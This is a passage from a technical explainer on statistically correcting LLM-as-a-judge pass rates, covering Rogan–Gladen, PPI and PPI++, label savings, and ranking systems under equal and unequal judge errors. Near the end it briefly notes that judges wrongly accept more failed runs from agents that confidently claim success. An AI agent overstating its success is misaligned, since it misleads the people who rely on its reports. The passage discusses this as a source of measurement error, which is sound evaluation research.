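Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. The calculation first adds one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection by the judge to each human-rated group, and about two of each to the test items. It then shifts the centre of the interval slightly and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. For the example, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.70.

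*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested the Lang–Reiczigel interval on nearly a million simulated data sets. Four older intervals contained the true rate much less than 95% of the time. Three of those treat the sensitivity and false-accept rate as known exactly, so they leave out the uncertainty in those two rates, which is often the largest source of error. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian one both came close to 95%, and the Bayesian interval was slightly shorter.

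Lee and colleagues ran a similar simulation for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-accept rate of 0.3. They used 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, half of which were valid, and ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates between 0 and 1. The usual interval around the uncorrected judged rate almost never contained the true rate, except at the few values where the judge's errors nearly cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every true rate tested.

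Another test of the method used Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The rate was the share of comparisons a model won, and GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. For each of six models, a random 10% of the human votes were used for calibration, and the win rate was estimated on the rest. This was repeated with 100 random splits. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of splits.

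The intervals were wide, though, at 0.18 to 0.27 from end to end. They can separate GPT-4, which won 85% of its human votes, from LLaMA-13B, which won 21%, but not from Claude-v1, which won 79%.

### Impossible rates and weak judges

The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a rate between 0 and 1 only if the judged rate lies between $f$ and $s$. With the example's calibration figures, a judged rate of 0.37 gives −0.05, and a judged rate of 0.97 gives 1.04.

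A corrected rate can fall below zero with ordinary data. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If one more of those 32 uninfected people had tested positive, the estimated false-positive rate would have been 6.3%, above the survey's 5.3% positive rate, and the corrected prevalence would have been −1%.

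Flor and colleagues' estimates fell below 0 or above 1 in 4% of their simulated data sets. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with 0 and an estimate above 1 with 1. Flor and colleagues warn that an impossible value can also mean the calibration items don't represent the items under study, in which case it may be better not to correct the rate until someone finds the reason.

Correcting the rate can add more error than it removes when the judge is weak. Judge B, the poor ranker, also has a judged rate of 0.73, but its $J$ is 0.175. The correction again gives 0.60, with a 95% margin of 0.38. The corrected rate's standard error is 19 points, which is larger than the 13-point overestimate in the uncorrected rate. Roughly one calibration sample in 15 would give a corrected rate below 0 or above 1.

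With few labels, the correction can also worsen the estimates from a good judge. Lee and colleagues checked how often the estimated win rates put the six Arena models in the right order. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the uncorrected rates never did, and the corrected rates did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the uncorrected order was right in 86% of splits, but the corrected order was right in only 46%. The correction helped GPT-4.1 only when they used 40% of the votes for calibration. The corrected order was then right in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the uncorrected order.

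### Starting from the human labels instead

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same data but subtracts the judge's average excess on the calibration sample from the judged rate on the test items: 0.73 − 0.13 = 0.60. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a general way to combine a few trustworthy measurements with many machine predictions. The resulting confidence intervals are valid however bad the judge is, though a worse judge makes them wider.

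They can become wider than the interval from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight $\lambda$, which controls how much the judge contributes. For a validity rate, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar h + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{cal}}),$$

where $\bar h$ is the human-rated rate on the calibration sample, and $p_{\text{test}}$ and $p_{\text{cal}}$ are the judged rates on the two sets of items. A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. With $m$ calibration items, the weight that minimizes the variance is

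$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\theta(1-\theta)J}{p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.56 in the example.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate has this form too, with a weight of $1/J$, or 1.82. So the methods differ only in how much they adjust the estimate when the judge accepts a larger share of the test items than of the calibration items. If both sets are random draws from one pool, the difference between these shares is due to chance, but it is still informative because a calibration sample that happened to contain few valid items would also tend to have a low judged rate. PPI++ adds back just over half of the difference, while Rogan–Gladen adds back nearly twice the difference.

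The table gives each method's 95% margin for the example's judge, judge A, and for the weaker judge B.

| Method | Weight, judge A | Margin, judge A | Weight, judge B | Margin, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.068 | 0 | 0.068 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.82 | 0.102 | 5.71 | 0.379 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.064 | 1 | 0.087 |
| PPI++ | 0.56 | 0.057 | 0.18 | 0.067 |

These margins assume that the calibration items are a random sample from the same pool as the test items, that the items are independent, and that the judge's model and prompt stay the same. If the 200 items were ten answers to each of 20 questions, the true margins would probably be larger. The formulas are also large-sample approximations. The researcher has to estimate the best $\lambda$ from the data, so the guarantee that PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone is reliable only when there are enough labels.

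Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the order in the table holds whenever the calibration sample is random and the judge is imperfect but better than chance. Under these conditions, PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen, and PPI++ with the best weight does at least as well as PPI. For yes-or-no verdicts, no other regular method that uses only the verdicts and labels can improve on PPI++ in large samples.

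In their simulations, each data set had 2,000 items, and people labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of them. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge was right on only 60% of valid items and 60% of invalid items, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

They also used Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pairing had 414 to 494 votes, and they used 10% of these for calibration. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they ruled out almost nothing, while those from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But the textbook interval from the 40 to 50 human votes alone would have been only about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. PPI++ was clearly the better way to use these judges, but with so few labels, using the human votes alone may have been just as good.

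### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between human and judge verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.37 in the example. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that using the judge can't make a human label worth more than $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, however many items the judge rates. The limit applies to every unbiased method that sees only the verdicts and the labels. In the example it is 1.58, so the 200 labels can be worth at most about 317. With 1,000 test items, PPI++ makes them worth 289.

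Their best-known result concerns judges that are no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. If the judge agrees with the human reference at least half the time, but no more often than the reference accepts the model's answers, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

This condition doesn't hold in the running example, where agreement is 0.81 and the human-rated rate is 0.60, but the saving is still below two. It does hold if the same judge evaluates a system whose human-rated rate is 0.95. Agreement rises to 0.93, but $\rho^2$ falls to 0.20, so 200 labels are worth at most 250. The judge is least useful for the best systems because nearly all their items are valid and its verdicts contain little information about which ones aren't.

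High agreement between the judge and human raters doesn't guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose people accept 90% of items and the judge accepts a random 90%. They agree 82% of the time, and the judge's rate matches the human rate on average. But the judge's verdict on an item doesn't help predict the human verdict, so using the judge saves no labels. A researcher who already knew that the judge was unbiased could use its rate directly, but finding that out takes as many labels as estimating the human rate without the judge.

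Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. The limit stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings slightly. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the measured savings are out of date, but the theorem applies to any judge.

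A judge can save more human labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, if the judge makes half as many errors as the evaluated model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Choosing which items people label, instead of sampling them uniformly, can also help somewhat.

With a random calibration sample, even if test items are unlimited, Rogan–Gladen has a smaller variance than the human labels alone only if the same $\rho^2$ is above one half. So wherever the factor-two limit of Dorner and colleagues applies, Rogan–Gladen can't improve on the human labels.

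Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from real judges. When a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before Rogan–Gladen can beat human-only labelling. At 90%, it does so only when the human-rated rate is between 0.17 and 0.83. They measured seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, on Arena comparisons that involved Alpaca-13B, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a different set of comparisons. These results apply to Rogan–Gladen, and the same judges might still reduce the number of human labels needed with PPI++.

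To get a margin of 0.05 in the running example, researchers would need about 370 human labels without the judge. With unlimited judge labels, they would need about 630 human labels for Rogan–Gladen, 270 for PPI and 230 for PPI++.

### What has to stay the same

The advantage of PPI++ depends on drawing the calibration items from the same pool as the test items. Researchers often label a calibration sample once and reuse it for new systems. The share of valid items among the new systems' outputs then differs from the sample's, even if the judge accepts valid and invalid items at the same rates as before.

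This example again uses the better system, which has a human-rated rate of 0.95 and a judged rate of 0.92. Each method below uses the old calibration sample, in which people accepted 60%.

| Method | What has to stay the same | Estimate (true rate 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Human-rated rate | 0.60 |
| PPI++ | Human-rated rate and judged rate | 0.71 |
| Precision-based correction | Share of valid items among those the judge accepts, and among those it rejects | 0.73 |
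| PPI | Judge's average excess | 0.79 |
| No correction | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel | 0.92 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and false-accept rate | 0.95 |

PPI subtracts the 13 points by which the judge's rate was too high on the weaker items, but on the new items the judge is about three points too strict. Every correction except Rogan–Gladen does worse here than no correction. Rogan–Gladen's large weight now helps, because the difference between the two judged rates reflects a real change in quality.

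Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that kept the share of valid test items at 0.5 and varied the share in the calibration sample from 0.25 to 0.75. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. With a calibration share of 0.25 and their judge's error rates, PPI would give 0.40 on average.

Rogan–Gladen can also go wrong if the judge's error rates change between systems, which is the main danger in reusing one calibration sample. If the false-accept rate rose from 0.40 to 0.50 while the human-rated rate stayed at 0.60, the judged rate would be 0.77. Rogan–Gladen would then estimate 0.67 and PPI 0.64. Both are too high, but Rogan–Gladen's error is larger because it multiplies the unexpected shift in the judged rate by $1/J$.

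The choice therefore depends on where the labels come from. PPI++ is best if they come from a random sample of the items under study, while Rogan–Gladen is safer if they come from an old sample from another system, as long as there is reason to believe that the judge's error rates carry over. Comparing the judge's acceptance rates on the calibration and test items is a quick check for differences between the two pools. With 200 calibration and 1,000 test items from the same pool, the rates should differ by more than about seven percentage points only 5% of the time. A larger gap suggests that the pools differ, but a small one doesn't show that they are the same.

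### Choosing which items people label

The simplest design is to pick calibration items at random from the pool, before anyone looks at the judge's verdicts, and to hide those verdicts from the raters. Every method above can use such a sample.

Many audits cover only the items that the judge accepted, since only those will go into the dataset. Similarly, in medicine, confirming a diagnosis is usually limited to people with at least one positive test, as Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*. For the example's judge, such an audit would give the precision of 0.78 and therefore the floor of 57% on the valid share of the pool. It would miss the valid items that the judge rejected, which make up another 3% of the pool. It also can't give the judge's sensitivity, which both the Rogan–Gladen formula and the break-even rate require.

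A small audit of rejected items supplies much of the missing information. If people checked 60 randomly chosen rejections and found none valid, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of rejections were valid. False rejections would then make up at most 1.3% of the pool.

Researchers can also decide in advance how many accepted and how many rejected items to label, because the judge's verdicts are already known. The estimate then has to weight each group by its share of the pool:

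$$\hat\theta = p \times \text{precision} + (1-p) \times \text{share of valid items among the judge's rejections}.$$

In the example, the corrected rate is 0.73 × 0.78 + 0.27 × 0.11 = 0.60. Labelling 146 accepted and 54 rejected items, in proportion to the pool, gives a margin of 0.057, the same as PPI++. Labelling 100 of each raises the margin to 0.064 but finds about 11 false rejections instead of six, which helps if the aim is to learn how the judge fails.

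Forgetting the weights can seriously distort the corrected rate. In a sample of 100 accepted and 100 rejected items, people would approve about 78 of the first group and 11 of the second. Without weights, the sensitivity would seem to be 78/89, or 0.88, and the false-accept rate 22/111, or 0.20. Putting these into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a "corrected" rate of 0.78, which is further from the truth than the judged rate of 0.73.

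Lee and colleagues propose choosing the numbers of human-accepted and human-rejected items instead. A pilot with about ten items of each kind gives rough error rates, and a formula then divides the remaining labels between the two kinds to shorten the interval. With the example's error rates, the formula gives about 102 rejected and 98 accepted items, compared with 80 and 120 in the random sample, and the Rogan–Gladen margin falls from 0.102 to 0.097. But nobody knows the human verdict on an item until someone has labelled it, so finding 102 rejected items would mean labelling about 255. The design therefore mainly suits researchers who already have labelled items to choose from. It also rules out PPI and PPI++ unless the sample is reweighted, because the sample's share of valid items no longer matches the pool's.

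### When the error rates are known only within limits

When researchers know roughly how often a judge errs but have too few labels to measure it well, maximum likelihood can combine that knowledge with the labels. It finds the values of $\theta$, $s$ and $f$ that make six observed counts most probable: the four cells of the calibration table and the numbers of test items that the judge accepted and rejected. Without further restrictions, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

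The constrained version, from Shen and colleagues, keeps the sensitivity $s$ and the false-accept rate $f$ within their 75% credible intervals. In the example, these would be about 0.92 to 0.97 for $s$ and 0.34 to 0.46 for $f$.

Suppose the judge had accepted 80% of the test items instead of 73%. Unconstrained maximum likelihood would give a validity rate of 0.64 and a false-accept rate of 0.48. The constraint caps the false-accept rate at 0.46, so a higher validity rate has to account for some of the extra acceptances, and the estimated validity rate rises by a little under one percentage point. Tighter limits would move it further towards the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which is 0.73 in this case.

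If the researcher knew both error rates exactly, the margin in the original example would shrink from 0.057 to 0.040. But by Shen and colleagues' approximation, fixing the false-accept rate at 0.35 when it is really 0.40 makes the estimate 2.4 points too high. An error of just over four points in that rate is enough to cancel the gain in accuracy. The bias matters more as the researcher collects more data, because the random error shrinks while the bias remains.

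Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe chatbot replies. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of methods such as PPI++, roughly the reduction that 10% more labels would give. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

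A 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, so in over 40% of samples at least one of the two error rates will fall outside its limits. The experiments suggest that accepting this risk is often worthwhile, but the paper's theory covers fixed error rates, not limits estimated from the same labels. The quality of the items determines which error rate needs the more careful limits. At a validity rate of 0.95, a mistake in the assumed sensitivity shifts the estimate 19 times as far as an equal mistake in the false-accept rate.

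## Comparisons when the judge errs equally on every system

Researchers often only want to know which of two systems is better, and for that they may not need to correct either rate. If the judge has the same sensitivity $s$ and false-accept rate $f$ for both systems, its leniency doesn't change their order.

### Why the order survives

Suppose humans would accept shares $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the two systems' items. Writing $J$ for $s-f$ (Youden's J), the linear relation gives the average judged rates as

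$$p_1 = f + J\theta_1, \qquad p_2 = f + J\theta_2.$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $f$:

$$p_1 - p_2 = J(\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

So the judged difference has the same sign as the human-rated difference whenever $J$ is positive. If $J$ is 0, every system gets the same judged rate, and if $J$ is negative, the order reverses. Since $J$ can't exceed 1, the judged gap is never wider than the human-rated one, apart from sampling error.

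In the running example, $J$ is 0.55. A system with a human-rated rate of 0.60 gets a judged rate of 0.73, and one at 0.40 gets 0.62, so a gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.11. The judged rate is 22 points too high for the weaker system and 13 points too high for the stronger one, because the weaker system produces more invalid items for the judge to accept. The order also holds across the break-even rate. A system at 0.95 gets a judged rate of 0.92, still well above the 0.73 for the system at 0.60.

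Dividing the judged gap by $J$ recovers the human-rated gap, 0.11/0.55 = 0.20. With the example's 200 calibration items, $J$ could plausibly be from 0.44 to 0.66, so the corrected gap could be from 0.17 to 0.25 before allowing for sampling error in the judged rates.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a judge that errs equally on every system as a "linear filter" that scales true differences by $J$. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, proves the same result for successive versions of an AI agent and credits it to work on measurement error by Bross (1954) and Copeland and colleagues (1977).

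Epidemiologists call equal errors nondifferential misclassification. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* says that measuring an exposure with such errors biases the estimated effect towards zero, with some exceptions. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* applies the rule to a yes-or-no outcome, whether a patient responded to treatment. If the errors are the same in both treatment groups and independent of other errors, the treatment looks less effective than it is.

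Ignaz Semmelweis, who studied childbed fever in nineteenth-century Vienna, used a measure that resembles a judge that never rejects a valid item. He counted all deaths among new mothers, including those from other causes, so his measure had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity somewhat below that. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* re-examines a difference of 8.0 percentage points in mortality between two periods. Only specificities of 91% or more gave possible results. If the errors were equal in both periods, $J$ would therefore be at least 0.91 and the true difference at most 8.8 points. The corrected difference changed markedly only when the specificity differed between the periods.

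Hiding the system's name from the judge doesn't guarantee that it errs equally on every system. As Li points out, a new version might solve tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise. The judge's sensitivity would then be lower for that version, even if the judge treated both versions' answers to any one task alike.

When two systems attempt the same tasks, the gap comes entirely from tasks that one solves and the other doesn't, and judging may be harder on those. On AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,106 web-agent runs with expert labels, Li found an average $J$ of 0.55 on such tasks and 0.67 on the rest. A researcher who used the overall $J$ would then underestimate how much the gap had shrunk. (The judges in that data also made somewhat different errors on different agents, so the figures are only a rough guide to what equal errors would do.)

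### Differences, ratios and failure rates

"System 1 is better" and "system 1 produces 50% more valid items" are both relative claims, but only the claim about order survives intact.

| Comparison of the two systems | Human-rated | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Which has more valid items | System 1 | System 1 |
| Difference in validity rates | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ratio of validity rates | 0.60/0.40 = 1.50 | 0.73/0.62 = 1.18 |
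| Ratio of failure rates | 0.60/0.40 = 1.50 | 0.38/0.27 = 1.41 |
| Ratio of the odds of a valid item | 2.25 | 1.66 |

The ratio of validity rates suffers most from leniency because the judge adds the same constant, $f$, to both rates:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{f + J\theta_1}{f + J\theta_2}.$$

In the example, $f$ is 0.40, and this constant makes up more than half of each judged rate. As a result, a 50% advantage in valid items appears as an 18% advantage in the judged rates.

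For failure rates the constant is the judge's miss rate, $1-s$, which is only 0.05 here:

$$\frac{1-p_2}{1-p_1} = \frac{(1-s) + J(1-\theta_2)}{(1-s) + J(1-\theta_1)}.$$

If the judge never rejects what humans accept, this constant is zero, $J$ cancels, and the ratio of failure rates is exact. So with a lenient judge of high sensitivity, "system 1 fails a third less often" is a much safer claim than "system 1 succeeds 50% more often". With the judge in the example, the measured reduction in failures would be 29%, where the true figure is 33%. With a strict judge that never accepts what humans reject, the ratio of validity rates is exact instead.

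Even a small miss rate can noticeably shrink the ratio between two systems' failure rates when both systems are very good. If the human-rated validity rates are 0.95 and 0.90, the second system fails twice as often as the first. The judged failure rates are 0.078 and 0.105, a ratio of only 1.35, because most of the better system's apparent failures are valid items that the judge rejected.

A judge with a positive $J$ that errs equally on every system exactly preserves the ratios between gaps in the human-rated rates. Suppose three versions of a system have human-rated rates of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, and judged rates of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.785. The first upgrade raised the human-rated rate by 0.20 and the second by 0.10, while the judged rate rose by 0.11 and then 0.055, so the first improvement is twice the second on both measures.

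### More items for the same comparison

A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. A researcher needs about 95 human verdicts per system, or about 280 judge verdicts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.60 and 0.40 at the usual 5% level. With only 50 items from each system, human raters would put the two in the wrong order about 2% of the time and the judge about 10%.

Judge verdicts are cheap, so tripling the number of items is often affordable, but a weak judge can require so many items that the comparison becomes too expensive. Judge B, the poor ranker from earlier, has a $J$ of 0.175, so it would shrink the gap to 0.035, and the comparison would need about 2,600 items per system.

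Judging the same tasks for both systems doesn't avoid this loss. Li shows that, under suitable conditions, a test on $N$ judged tasks has the same power as one on $N\rho_D^2$ human-labelled tasks, where $\rho_D$ is the correlation between the judged and human-rated differences on each task. The median correlation on AgentRewardBench was 0.46, so 100 judged tasks would give about the same power as 21 human-labelled ones.

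A researcher who only wants to compare systems should therefore look for a judge with a high $J$, even if another judge's rate is closer to the human one. Collot and colleagues give an example in which two judges look for policy violations, which make up 8.3% of the items. One judge has 85% accuracy and a $J$ of 0.61, and the other has 90% accuracy and a $J$ of 0.49. The less accurate judge would preserve more of a difference between systems.

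One simulation covered 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which then ranked five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy, which is $(J+1)/2$, picked the judge that ranked the models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy and 62% for the F1 score. Each judge had the same error rates for every model, so the result supports choosing by balanced accuracy only under that condition.

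The choice of cutoff also changes for comparisons. In the running example, raising the lowest accepted score from 3 to 4 made the judged rate much worse for a very good system, but it raises $J$ from 0.55 to 0.65 and cuts the number of items needed for this comparison from 280 to about 230.

### Studies in which the order held

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to reason about freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights using one of three prompts: one with no guidance on method, one with steps written by a legal expert, and one based on the court's own guide. Three senior law students and three language-model judges scored the results. Both groups ranked the expert prompt first, the guide-based prompt second and the unguided prompt last.

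The judges did much worse on individual cases, where their scores for how thoroughly the model had reasoned correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The two findings are compatible because averaging over cases removes much of the random disagreement. Judge B's verdicts correlate with the human ones at about 0.19, but the judge would still order two systems correctly given enough items.

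The study also shows that judges can rank systems in the same order as human raters without reproducing every gap between them. The judges scored thoroughness slightly lower than the students did, but the gap between the expert and unguided prompts was about the same, 0.52 points for the judges and 0.50 for the students on a five-point scale. The gap between the expert prompt and the guide was 0.13 for the judges and 0.23 for the students. These are average scores, so the formula for yes-or-no verdicts doesn't apply directly, and with 22 cases the differences could be due to chance.

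*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that three models ranked the same with or without a strict judge's classifications. A program first marked each field of a generated citation as correct, missing or unresolved, and the judge then classified the unresolved fields as partly correct, taken from another paper, or invented. In a sample of 521 unresolved fields, the judge classified 265 as partly correct, while a human annotator classified 312 that way. Excluding the fields the judge had classified raised the measured accuracy of all three models but did not change their order.

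This is good evidence that the ranking didn't depend on the judge, but a weak test of whether the judge errs equally on every system. The judge handled only 6.4% of the fields and could not mark any of them fully correct, so its strictness could not change the accuracy figures that determined the ranking.

The judge had much more influence in a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, had some pairs of employees follow a fixed procedure for writing a plan with an AI assistant and let other pairs work as they liked. GPT-4o-mini graded the plans out of 22. Pairs with the fixed procedure averaged 10.7, and the others averaged 15.6. Employees then did a separate writing task alone, which the judge graded out of 20.

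Human raters who didn't know the conditions graded a sample. The judge's scores were higher than theirs by 4.2 points on the first task and 5.5 on the second. This gap did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.18 and p = 0.12), and Farach and colleagues conclude that differential grading error doesn't distort their treatment effects. If the judge really did add the same number of points in both conditions, its scores would give exactly the right difference between conditions. On the first task, the human raters and the judge also favoured the same condition, which supports the direction of the result.

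### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

The evidence that the judge's excess was equal in both conditions is weak, because only 61 documents had complete ratings from two people. That is about 30 per task, or 15 per condition if they were evenly split. If the excess varied between documents with a standard deviation of four points, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between conditions only if that difference were about four points, and the treatment effect was only five points.

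There was also reason to expect the judge's error to differ between the two sets of plans. Its scores on the first task rose with document length (a correlation of 0.65), and plans averaged 454 words with the fixed procedure and 740 without it. Adjusting for length reduced the effect from 5.0 points to 3.3. Longer plans may really have been better, so this doesn't prove that the judge was biased, but a p-value of 0.18 is too high to rule out bias.

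With yes-or-no verdicts, a researcher testing whether the judge errs equally on every system should compare sensitivity and the false-accept rate separately, rather than compare the excess. The judge in the running example has the same error rates on both systems, yet its excess is 13 points for one and 22 for the other. With enough labels, a researcher comparing the excess would find a significant difference in leniency and might wrongly conclude that the judge's ranking of the systems was unreliable. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) makes this point for comparisons between prompts.

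Those comparisons need many labels. Crayton audited a scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, but a test of whether all six rates were equal gave p = 0.105. Each prompt had only 20 to 38 responses on which the scorer could make that error. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 292 such responses per prompt. (The reference labels came from another language model, so the audit measures disagreement between models.)

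In the running example, 200 human labels for each system would include 80 rejected items from the stronger system and 120 from the weaker one. That is enough to reliably detect a 20-point difference in false-accept rates, but a difference that large could already reverse the systems' ranking. It is more useful to report a confidence interval for the difference in each error rate and check whether any value inside it would change the conclusion.

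### Agreement on a short ranking

Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a judge that ranked them at random would match the human order one time in six. The court study's three judges agreed with each other more than the students did, so they don't provide three independent confirmations.

Longer rankings can still be hard to interpret. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges make 4,000 comparisons between chatbot answers from nine systems, all of which people had already voted on. Two judges each ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human ranking, two others each differed on 6, and the fifth differed on 15. But for every judge, errors placed at random could plausibly have produced a ranking just as close to the human one. With nine systems, the ranking alone couldn't show whether a judge's errors favoured particular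 systems.

Some papers compare judges only with each other. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well language models recognise people, found that three judges differed in strictness but ranked groups of people in the same order. That agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one judge's cutoff, but all three could share an error that favours the same group.

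A judge and human raters can also rank systems in the same order but disagree greatly about the size of the gap between them. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and one human rater both preferred code tidied by a language model over the raw version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times the human's. With yes-or-no verdicts, equal errors can only shrink a gap, so a clearly wider judged gap on the same items would suggest that the errors are unequal. With graded scores, the gap may be wider because the judge uses more of the scale.

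A ranking that matches the human one perfectly doesn't show that the judge errs equally on every system, especially when the systems are far apart. Suppose three systems have human-rated validity rates of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The judge in the example would give them 0.51, 0.675 and 0.84. If it accepted 60% of the weakest system's invalid items instead of 40%, that system's judged rate would rise to 0.67, and the ranking would still match the human one. The same judge could easily misrank two systems whose human-rated rates are only a few points apart.

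In real data, Li found that three judges' rankings of 35 coding agents had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the results of software tests. The agents' success rates ran from 20% to 78%. But when the same judges compared 20 pairs of related versions, their errors were detectably unequal between the two versions in 32 of the 60 comparisons.

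## Comparisons when the judge errs more on some systems

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the weaker system's invalid items instead of 40%, perhaps because that system's failures look more convincing. Humans still accept 60% of the better system's items and 40% of the weaker one's. The better system's judged rate stays at 0.73, but the weaker one's rises from 0.62 to 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.74. The weaker system now scores one percentage point higher, and judging more items would only make this wrong order look more certain.

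The judge's excess for a system is the judged rate minus the human-rated rate. The error in the judged gap between two systems equals the difference between their excesses, as Crayton shows for comparisons between prompts. Here the excess is 0.13 for the better system and 0.34 for the weaker one. The difference of 0.21 is slightly more than the true gap of 0.20, so the order reverses.

The same condition can be written in terms of the error rates. If system 1 is better and each system has its own sensitivity and false-accept rate, then

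$$p_1 - p_2 = J_1(\theta_1-\theta_2) - \left[(1-\theta_2)(f_2-f_1) + \theta_2(s_2-s_1)\right].$$

The first term is the gap we would see if the judge had the same error rates on both systems, which is 0.11 in the example. The bracketed term is the amount the weaker system gains from unequal error rates, and the order of the systems reverses when it exceeds the first term. If only the false-accept rates differ, the order reverses when they differ by more than 0.11/0.60, or about 0.18.

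Much smaller differences in the judge's error rates are enough when the systems are close. The last two columns below give how much one error rate would have to change from the example judge's usual rate to produce a tie.

| Human-rated rates | Judged gap with equal errors | Rise in false-accept rate on the weaker system | Fall in sensitivity on the better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
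| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

For two very good systems, the judge's false-accept rate hardly matters because there are few invalid items to accept. But a three-point drop in the judge's sensitivity on the better system would hide that system's lead. This could happen if the better system solved problems in ways the judge didn't recognise.

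### Why the error rates differ

Some systems' failures are more likely to convince a judge than others'. Sun and colleagues found that judges of computer tasks relied heavily on the agent's own account, so they should wrongly accept more failed runs from an agent that confidently claims success than from one that admits it failed.

Judges also tend to share mistakes with the systems they judge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each model used this way overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, and understated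 the accuracy of stronger ones.

In the extreme case, where a judge accepts only answers that match its own, a copy of the judge would score 100% and a perfect model would score only the judge's accuracy. Judges that read an answer and its reasoning may do better, since they can accept a correct argument they wouldn't have produced. But an older model used as a judge may still underrate newer models that are more accurate than it is.

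Harder items are another source of unequal errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, judges with a basic prompt were right on 98% of the items in a "nearly agree" group but on 62% of the ambiguous ones, and 83% of their errors on the ambiguous items were lenient. A judge would therefore probably be more lenient toward a system that produces more borderline answers or that people use for harder tasks.

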